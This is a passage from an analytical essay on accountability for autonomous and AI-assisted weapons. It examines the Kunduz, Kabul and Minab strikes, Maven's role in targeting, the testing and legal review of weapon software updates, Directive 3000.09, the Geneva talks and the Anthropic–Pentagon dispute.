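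Crootof's proposal would, if the payments were large, give states a reason to be careful even when no prosecutor could prove a crime. But states would have to agree to it first, and those with the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most.

### Three strikes that people approved

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, although the hospital was on the no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. The United States paid about $6,000 for each death. The crew had been looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without a proper briefing, some of their communications equipment failed, and they matched the hospital by eye to a description of the target building.

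On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they thought its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an American aid organisation. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

In the third strike, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and there has been no final count.

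| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10, including 7 children | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| American inquiry | Redacted report published after seven months | Main findings announced after two months | Reportedly almost complete for months, but unpublished |
| Sanctions | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted | None | None announced |
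| Payments | About $6,000 per death | Promised to the family | None announced |

The Kunduz inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The 16 received reprimands, lost their commands or had to retrain. In the Kabul case, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law, only an honest mistake made worse by confirmation bias and poor communication. The defence secretary then accepted a recommendation to punish no one.

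Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported in March that the Pentagon had put a general from outside Central Command in charge of a formal investigation into the strike, which hit a school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that, by October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news.ru wrote that the causes were still officially unexplained. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but this would achieve little if the Pentagon never declared it complete.

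A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission wrote that the Americans were aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). It also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but doesn't mean that anyone knew the building was a school. The legal finding rests on the mission's statement that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026).

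That is the Galić standard, and meeting it would probably not be enough to convict an individual under the ICC's later rulings. This has no practical effect for now, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. The mission's findings aren't binding, and Gulf News reports that the White House and State Department rejected them.

People approved all three strikes, and no one has faced a criminal court for any of them. This weakens the claim that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, because much of that gap already exists. It is even stronger evidence against the reply that existing law is enough if states apply it.

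### What AI did at Minab

Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. These sources blamed the people who built the target list for missing changes in satellite pictures and for overlooking, or failing to record, public information about the school. The compound was a fixed target, the kind analysts choose long in advance. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, because even an internet search could have revealed it.

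In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures show walls separating it from the base by 2017 and play markings on the ground by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed it into Maven, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. With the software, much of the work of preparing the list took only minutes.

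According to the same officials, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Nobody has explained why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But the company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. This suggests that the earlier version did not make the check those staff were relying on.

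The two accounts mostly fit together. The original error was human and years old. The software then carried it into the war plan, and people who trusted the software checked less, which is an error of omission. One detail from the UN mission fits less well. Ynetnews reports that the Americans failed to verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

No public evidence shows that AI first identified the school as a target or decided to attack it, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes. The role of Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven, is unknown. CounterPunch's *The Machine and the Schoolhouse* (2026), an opinion article, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude in the strike. He added that the use didn't violate the company's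 red lines because a person had made the final decision.

Maven was a decision-support system here, not an autonomous weapon, so the case is little help in deciding whether a machine can be a subordinate. It is closer to the known defect and the ignored warning, except that the person who noticed the problem could not reach those who chose the target. The inquiry also found that no one from the military's civilian-protection teams had reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If a court had the power to hear the case, it would probably ask who cut the team as well as who approved the strike.

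### The logs an inquiry would need

The burnt-out ambulance would look much the same in all four versions of the hypothetical case. An inquiry could tell the versions apart only from records, and it would need different records for each.

To establish that the defect was known, investigators need the test reports, the exact software version on the drone, and proof of who received the reports and when. For the ignored warning, they need a time-stamped record of the operator's screen and every command the operator gave. They also need to know whether the radio link was working, because an operator who pressed the abort button during jamming is in a very different position from one who never pressed it. For the search area, they need the original boundaries, the name of the person who approved them, and the maps and hospital lists available at the time. To recognise an unforeseeable fault, they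 need the raw sensor data and the confidence score for the software's classification, so that engineers can test whether the same input produces the same mistake.

In the Minab case, a log of everything Maven displayed would show the site as a military facility, because the database listed it as one. Investigators would also need the date when someone last checked each entry and any contrary notes in other systems.

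Much of the drone's record would be lost in the explosion. The drone could transmit its data before impact, but not if it is jammed or keeping radio silence. The army should therefore store the software version, target profile, search area and orders before launch. Those records could be enough to reveal a known defect or a carelessly chosen search area, though they couldn't show what the sensors detected in the last seconds.

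The Lieber Institute's article recommends that states require such logging so that courts can judge whether the harm was foreseeable. It also warns that victims may find it nearly impossible to obtain evidence if the system's design and training data are classified. The army under investigation would normally hold the logs and could delete them or keep them secret. An outside body could store a sealed copy from the day of the attack, and judges could examine secret parts in private. Without safeguards like these, the families of the four people in the ambulance would have to rely on the army's account of why they died.

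## Whether rules, testing and training keep pace with the technology

Investigators need to know which software version was on the drone because engineers may have changed the software many times since the tests. Frequent changes cause a different problem from fast attacks. A ship's crew has almost no time to think when a missile will arrive in 20 seconds, but they may have spent years learning how their gun behaves. If a weapon changes every few weeks, people can have plenty of time to check each target and still be wrong about what the weapon will do.

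Suppose testers find in March that the drone that searches for ammunition trucks mistakes ambulances for trucks at dusk. Lawyers approve it for daylight use only, and operators learn the rule. In April, the enemy covers its trucks with painted canvas, and the maker retrains the software to recognise them. The new version finds the trucks, but it now mistakes ambulances for trucks at noon as well. The tests and legal approval were for the old software, and the daylight rule that operators learned no longer prevents the error.

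When engineers update an autonomous weapon's software, they replace the version that was tested. An army can't avoid this by leaving the software alone, because a weapon that never changes becomes less accurate as the enemy learns to fool it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, treats the ability to make such changes quickly as a safeguard. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

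### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state in the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

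A lawyer reviewing a new rifle bullet mainly has to decide whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and that decision may hold for decades. With an autonomous weapon, much depends on how often it mistakes civilians for targets, and in what conditions. The lawyer therefore needs test results, and any conclusion covers only the version and conditions tested. Waiting for the results can delay fielding by months.

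The Pentagon has tried to speed up legal reviews of weapons that bring down drones. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 says lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, ExecutiveGov reported. The announcement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says "generally within 10 days", so ten days is a target. It also says the memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons or authorise anyone to break the law.

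Ten days for legal review is less alarming than it sounds, because the period starts only when the lawyers have their information, and a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link raises fewer legal questions than a weapon that targets people. But some counter-drone weapons fire at what they detect, and the Patriot shootdowns show that a defensive weapon can hit a crewed aircraft. The review also matters more for these weapons than for most, because an automatic gun that defends a base against drones under an operator's supervision doesn't need the senior approval that the directive requires for other autonomous weapons.

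The memo changes officials' incentives as well as their deadlines. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), its first version told them to treat delay as an operational risk. It also required them to explain every refusal in writing to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. A corrected version of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). There are good reasons for this, since unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. But officials must justify another week of tests immediately, while they may have to justify approving a badly tested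 weapon only after an accident.

In the first version, a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems would help coordinate a "fielding review". The corrected version omits that line, and completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. This gives a larger role to the adviser, whose task force exists to get counter-drone weapons into use. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change.

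### Testing

The directive requires realistic trials of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. A simple calculation shows why good trials take a long time. If a weapon wrongly attacks in a share *p* of encounters with civilian vehicles, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a mistake, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.05 when n is 299. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they need 2,995.

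A team that can run 20 field trials a day needs 15 days to reach the first standard and 150 days to reach the second. If the maker releases a new version every two weeks, a new version makes the results out of date a day before the shorter series ends, and the maker releases about ten new versions during the longer one.

Simulation is much faster, and the directive tells testers to use automated tools whenever feasible. A computer can run thousands of encounters overnight, but only with the weather, vehicles and tricks that somebody thought to include. Testers can also save time by checking only what has changed. This works fairly well for a new map display but badly for image recognition, because retraining the software to spot canvas-covered trucks can alter how it classifies ambulances. Testers should therefore repeat the same set of difficult cases on every version. The directive similarly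 requires tests after a change to show that critical safety features haven't got worse.

The counter-drone memo shortens testing by requiring officials to reuse earlier results. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also use relevant evidence that another part of the government has accepted. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, they can grant interim approval before the remaining paperwork is finished.

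Reusing test results avoids waste, because the Army and the Air Force don't each have to test the same gun for overheating. But after a software update, an official has to decide whether the change creates a new risk before ordering the tests that might reveal one. Surroundings can also matter more than the weapon. A gun that is safe on a desert range may not be safe beside a civilian airport, so approvers should interpret "same use" narrowly.

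AI is making software easier to change. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must be reviewed about as rigorously as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used, which could help an inquiry find the source of a fault. The rules are sensible, but AI can produce changes much faster than people can read them, so the person approving code could have too little time to check it properly, like a reviewer given a thousand proposed targets.

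### Training

The armed services must certify that operators know what a weapon can do and how to use it lawfully. They must also review the training periodically and make sure commanders understand the weapon's limits. Training slows fielding because crews have to leave other duties to attend, and an update may require them to retrain.

An update can be dangerous even if it improves the software's accuracy. Suppose version two of a drone's software waits for approval before each attack, while version three attacks after ten seconds unless the operator objects. An operator who learned on version two may look away to check a map, believing the drone can't attack in the meantime. On version three, it will attack if the operator takes more than ten seconds. The directive requires screens to show clearly which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator. This would help,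 but operators who have used version two for months may still act out of habit.

Old training can prepare people for the wrong threat, as it did for Patriot crews in 2003. Frequent updates could create the same mismatch within weeks. Crews need a short account of what each new version does differently and practice on cases it gets wrong. If there isn't time for that, a commander could keep the old version for crews who haven't trained on the new one.

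ExecutiveGov reports that the counter-drone memo counts a delivery as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely. No published account of the memo describes a reduction in the training requirement. How well this works will depend on whether commanders hold back a weapon with interim approval if its crew isn't ready.

### Review after a change

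The directive requires new senior approval for a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Officials must approve the modified weapon before development and again before fielding. This is the most important safeguard against outdated approvals, but requiring two approvals for every small correction would be unworkable.

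Small changes add up. If each of 20 updates changes how the software classifies a random 2% of objects, no single update looks substantial, but together they change the classification of about 33% of objects at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). The directive requires comparing the modified weapon with the approved version, not with last month's, so the accumulated changes should trigger a new review, though someone has to keep making that comparison. The services must monitor weapons for changes that call for more tests, but the directive leaves officials to judge what "substantially" means.

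An update can also make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous. A drone that attacks only targets its operator has chosen doesn't need senior approval, but it normally needs it if engineers add a mode in which the drone chooses targets itself. Regional commanders may not make or use such a modification without that approval. This rule is important for drones that are semi-autonomous only because of policy, since they may look exactly the same after the change.

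The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Separate sections of the directive require legal review and testing, so those duties still apply, but a waiver removes the senior officials' check that the services have carried them out.

Armies could speed up re-review of weapons by borrowing a practice from medical regulation. American regulators let makers of AI medical devices seek approval in advance for specified future changes, along with the tests that each change must pass. Similarly, officials might let engineers add new truck models to a weapon's targets without another review, as long as each version passed a fixed test on ambulances and buses. They might still require a full review before the weapon could search for people.

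### Directive 3000.09 and the missing update

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and didn't replace it until January 2023. The 2012 version required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and two rounds of senior approval, and the 2023 version kept both. The new version added a working group to advise the officials who approve weapons, and it incorporated the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. One of those principles requires that people be able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The 2023 version also waived the senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire at objects and not at people.

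In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon 90 days to issue the update and requires it to review the directive every year. The memorandum argues that previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. It also sets terms for AI companies and calls for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days.

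A yearly review makes sense after the previous version lasted ten years, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether the standard of human judgment should become stricter or looser. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could do that either by waiting for a person to approve each attack or by searching a large area that a general has approved. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the update applied that definition strictly to every weapon, a munition without a radio link would have trouble meeting it.

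The 90 days ran out in September. The Pentagon still hadn't released an update late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed a report by *The Washington Post*. No public report of its release had appeared by early December. So no published text shows what has changed, if anything, and the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. The delay is awkward because the targeting doctrine of April 2026 already anticipates fully autonomous weapons.

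### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, while the update was overdue, Hegseth said that the United States would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to supply more robotic and autonomous systems to all the armed services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

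Vincent reports that the team setting up the command intends, by 7 January 2027, to send President Trump a nominee to lead it, and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the team's memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems and to help the military adapt. The passage Vincent quotes doesn't mention testing or legal review. A single headquarters could still do both better than scattered drone programmes do, by keeping one record of software versions and sending each crew the right training. The plan also includes instructions to the services on creating careers in robotics, which should produce more experienced operators. But if superiors judge the command by how many systems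 it delivers and how fast, its officers will have a reason to see reviews as obstacles.

### What the Geneva text kept and dropped

The international rules change even more slowly. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 18 December 2025 they had a fairly detailed working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). They had agreed on its wording only provisionally, and nothing would be final until they agreed on everything.

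The draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States should provide it through measures such as

- having a person assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of the weapon's identifying, selecting and engaging functions,
- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements,
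- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning, and
- making sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself.

The wording on accountability was firmer. States and individuals would remain responsible for their decisions because they can't transfer responsibility to machines. States "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective ways to investigate possible violations.

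Opposition from Washington and Moscow made an agreement doubtful on 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The experts adopted a report with a weaker text by consensus in the early hours of the next morning. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The table draws on its account and on what delegates said at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

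| December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law | Kept, with a paragraph explaining how the two relate |
| Covers international law in general | Narrowed to international humanitarian law |
| Applies to design and development as well as use | References to design and development removed |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
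| Use only against military objects | Removed before the final session |
| No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself | Left for later discussion |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Left for later discussion |
| Testing to understand the weapon's effects | General aim kept, technical details left for later |
| People remain responsible and accountable | Kept, with practical arrangements left for later |

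IANS, again citing *The Washington Post*, also reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets that AI selects. The closest passage in the December draft, the one about a person assessing legal obligations, was already less demanding than approval of each target.

The experts also dropped a later addition, which appeared in a draft from July 2026. It required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for decisions that people could trace and explain. The ICRC argued in August that these requirements were essential for meaningful human control. Their removal leaves a gap, because testing can help a commander understand a weapon perfectly well and still show that it is unreliable. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but the text no longer directly requires the weapon to work reliably.

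Losing the clause on modifications matters most for weapons whose software keeps changing. The American delegation said the group hadn't had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons, and France also listed the issue as unfinished. A state can argue that Article 36 already covers major modifications because they create a new weapon, but without an agreed rule, each government decides what counts as major.

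The speed of the technology doesn't explain this omission, because diplomats don't have to write a rule for every new version. In three years the group had only 30 days of formal meetings, while a maker releasing a version every two weeks would have released 78. But a duty to review any significant change would apply even to software nobody has thought of yet, so it would go out of date much more slowly than a list of banned features.

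### What governments want and why

The United States argues that existing law requires human judgment and that a fixed standard could restrict its forces without restraining its enemies. At the September meeting, it praised the agreed text and asked for several more years of talks, with more sessions each year and smaller groups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they comply with the law, because technology and military practice are changing quickly. Such exchanges could spread good testing methods faster than a treaty would, but states would share the least about the weapons they want to keep secret.

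Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that international law fully applies and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. The American delegation had rejected the term "human control" in March, but the two governments disagree more about wording than about the outcome, since both would leave most of the decisions to the armed forces that use the weapons.

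The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two rules that were missing even from the July draft. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them. The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which are unlikely to lose that status before the attack. Both rules help when software changes often, because an inspector can check whether a weapon's target list includes people more easily than whether its latest software classifies them correctly.

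By September, 76 states supported negotiations on legally binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 are parties to the convention, up from 66 in an August count by Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. Austria told the September meeting that the technology was changing too fast to wait any longer, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa said that after more than a decade of talks the conference should provide a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wants a binding treaty but would accept one combined with political commitments. Panama doubted the value of repeating the same discussions and suggested cutting them to five days a year if states refused to negotiate.

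Other governments were more cautious. India wanted enough time to deliberate further and warned against stigmatising the technology. France would accept negotiations but said it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

The review conference in November reached a compromise, telling the experts to work on an instrument until 2028 but not settling whether it will be legally binding, Anews reported. This goes further than the previous mandate, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The 70 parties that support negotiations are a majority of the convention's 128, but the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text.

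## Whether the people who direct the machines can be trusted

Without a binding treaty, each government largely decides for itself how to use autonomous weapons, so much depends on the people who give the orders. Weapons tests can show whether a commander can trust a weapon to hit its intended targets and stop when ordered, but not whether the commander can be trusted to choose lawful targets, hold back when an attack would be wrong and admit mistakes.

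Suppose engineers build a drone that recognises ambulances perfectly and always obeys orders. A careful commander would use it to spare ambulances, but one who wanted to destroy a city's medical service could order it to attack them all, and the drone's accuracy and obedience would make that attack more destructive.

The memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 describes the US military as one of the most trusted institutions in American life and attributes that trust to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". But a chain of command passes on bad orders as well as good ones, so it matters whether leaders give lawful orders and whether anyone below them will refuse unlawful ones.

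### Distance and drone crews

Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in 2010 that crews who kill through a screen from thousands of miles away might develop a "PlayStation" mentality. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s give his warning some support. Milgram told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. The share of volunteers who went up to the highest level was 65% when the man was in another room and they could only hear him pounding on the wall, 40% when he was in the same room, and 30% when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

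Milgram's volunteers were least restrained when they couldn't see the victim, though, and drone crews often see a lot of the people they target. A crew may watch a man for days, including when he plays with his children, and then keep watching the site after the missile hits. Bomber pilots are physically closer to the people they kill but usually see much less of them.

Drone crews suffer some psychological harm. For *An Analysis of Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the 10–18% they cited for troops returning from deployment. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found similar rates of diagnosis and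 counselling in the two groups after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier mental health problems. Both studies may underestimate the harm, because pilots who admit to such problems can lose their permission to fly. Some of the strain has little to do with killing. In a related Air Force survey, crews complained most about staff shortages, shift work and long hours.

These studies are less informative about moral injury, the lasting distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. Moral injury involves guilt and shame more than fear, so a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress can miss it.

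The evidence makes it hard to believe that drone crews generally treat killing as a game. But it doesn't show that they can be trusted to hold fire, since someone can fire wrongly and still feel terrible afterwards. It also doesn't carry over well to autonomous weapons, because someone who launches a munition to search a distant valley may never see the people it kills. Their position is closer to that of Milgram's volunteers when the man they thought they were shocking was in another room.

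### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, argues that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. It isn't frightened or vengeful, and it wouldn't distort information to fit expectations, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. It could also record crimes by the soldiers beside it.

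For evidence about soldiers, Arkin used a 2006 survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 marines by an Army mental health team in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Some 17% thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

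The survey is good evidence that anger and loyalty to comrades lead soldiers to do wrong. But the 10% figure includes property damage, so it isn't a rate of unlawful killing, and the survey has no data on robots to compare with the data on soldiers. Soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues (2011) reported that after one American brigade in Iraq received ethics training, the share of soldiers who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from about 14% to 5%. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

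Arkin's robots would remove the anger of soldiers at the front, but the people who send the robots could still act in anger. A massacre with obedient robots might need only one officer and a few technicians, rather than the many people who must take part or look away when soldiers do the killing.

Ramos, the Ranger officer whose platoon fired on the wrong position in Afghanistan, draws a different lesson from human error. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave lethal decisions in close combat to people. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. His position fits Arkin's evidence fairly well, because software could warn an angry or mistaken soldier without taking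 over the decision.

#### Mercy and refusal

Critics of Arkin reply that soldiers also spare people they could legally kill. George Orwell, fighting in Spain in 1937, didn't shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow human being. Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), recalls a girl of about five or six who walked around his sniper team in Afghanistan, apparently reporting its position to the Taliban. He thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it.

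Programmers could forbid a robot to shoot children, but they would have more trouble anticipating a man with his trousers falling down. A robot that obeyed the law exactly would therefore sometimes kill people a decent soldier would spare. Nobody knows how often soldiers show such mercy, so we can't compare that with the 10% in the Army's survey.

Both sides can cite the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A few soldiers refused to fire. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked. He saved some lives, which a robot programmed only to obey would not have done. But most of the soldiers took part or did nothing to stop the killing, and robots that reliably refused to fire on unarmed people would have saved far more villagers.

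### The political cost of war

Leaders who send soldiers to war have to explain the soldiers' deaths to voters. If machines do the fighting, leaders may start wars they would otherwise have avoided. Even before autonomous weapons were common, the Obama administration argued in 2011 that American air operations in Libya did not need approval from Congress under the War Powers Resolution, partly because the risk to Americans was low, with no American ground troops and no sustained exchanges of fire.

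The best reply is *Moral Predators* (2010), in which the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders must not expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. If a drone can do a justified job equally well, sending a soldier to keep the war unpopular means risking that soldier's life to restrain politicians. Reducing the risk to soldiers could also make it easier to use force to stop a genocide. And a government has less reason to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a person. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an unmanned American aircraft, President Trump called off a strike that was expected to kill 150 people, saying it would not be proportionate.

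Strawser's reply is convincing as a defence of protecting soldiers, but it doesn't give leaders any other reason for restraint. They still face some financial and political pressure. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the US administration asked Congress for $67 billion for operations related to the conflict with Iran, and that opposition to the conflict helped to stall the annual defence bill. Legislatures could restrain leaders more directly by requiring the same vote for a robotic campaign as for sending troops.

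### Soldiers who refuse to fire on their own people

A leader who wants to attack protesters or cancel an election normally needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If the unit had consisted of robots, the plotters would have needed the cooperation of only the people who controlled them.

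But human armies carry out most coups, and soldiers often fire on their fellow citizens. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and the killing went ahead. Robots that accepted orders only from an elected government might make it harder for generals to overthrow it.

That is the strongest reply, but such robots would not protect citizens from an elected leader who refuses to leave office. The robots would need a second safeguard, such as software that accepts an order to act inside the country only if officials from separate institutions approve it. But anyone who can rewrite the software could remove the safeguard. For now, robots make up a small share of most armies and need many people to fuel, arm and repair them. Any of these people can refuse, so the danger grows as their number falls.

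### Wood's assumption of good faith

Wood, who defends weapons that nobody can call back, assumes that the companies and states behind them are at least trying to obey the law. He argues that discussing human control would otherwise be pointless, because people acting in bad faith would ignore any rule.

The assumption is reasonable when asking, as he does, whether a person can control a weapon that is out of reach, but less reasonable when deciding which weapons to permit. Many people are neither fully scrupulous nor willing to ignore every rule. An officer under pressure for results may draw a search area too wide and call it a military necessity, but draw it properly if an outside inspector will see the map. Similarly, tax laws matter even though some taxpayers cheat, because governments also audit taxpayers.

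If the people who direct the machines can't be trusted, human control protects civilians much less. Wood favours weapons that extend their user's will, but such a weapon would serve a murderer equally well. Rules would then have to depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether an army owns weapons designed to target people. They would also have to protect people who refuse orders or report crimes. Congress has taken small steps in this direction. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), if the Pentagon waives senior review of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days and give its reasons. It must also brief them on any change to the directive, though both requirements still rely on the Pentagon to report honestly.

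### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over whom to trust with military AI led to a lawsuit in 2026. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put one of the most advanced AI models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA) reports that, according to Anthropic's court filing, the company then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

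According to the March ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude was not ready for safe use in weapons or mass surveillance. For weapons, that is a doubt about the machine, and better engineering could remove it. But mass surveillance becomes more dangerous as the software improves, so an objection to it is at least partly a doubt about the people who would use it.

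The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military operations its product may support. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. In a strategy memo of the same date, he argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the President and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

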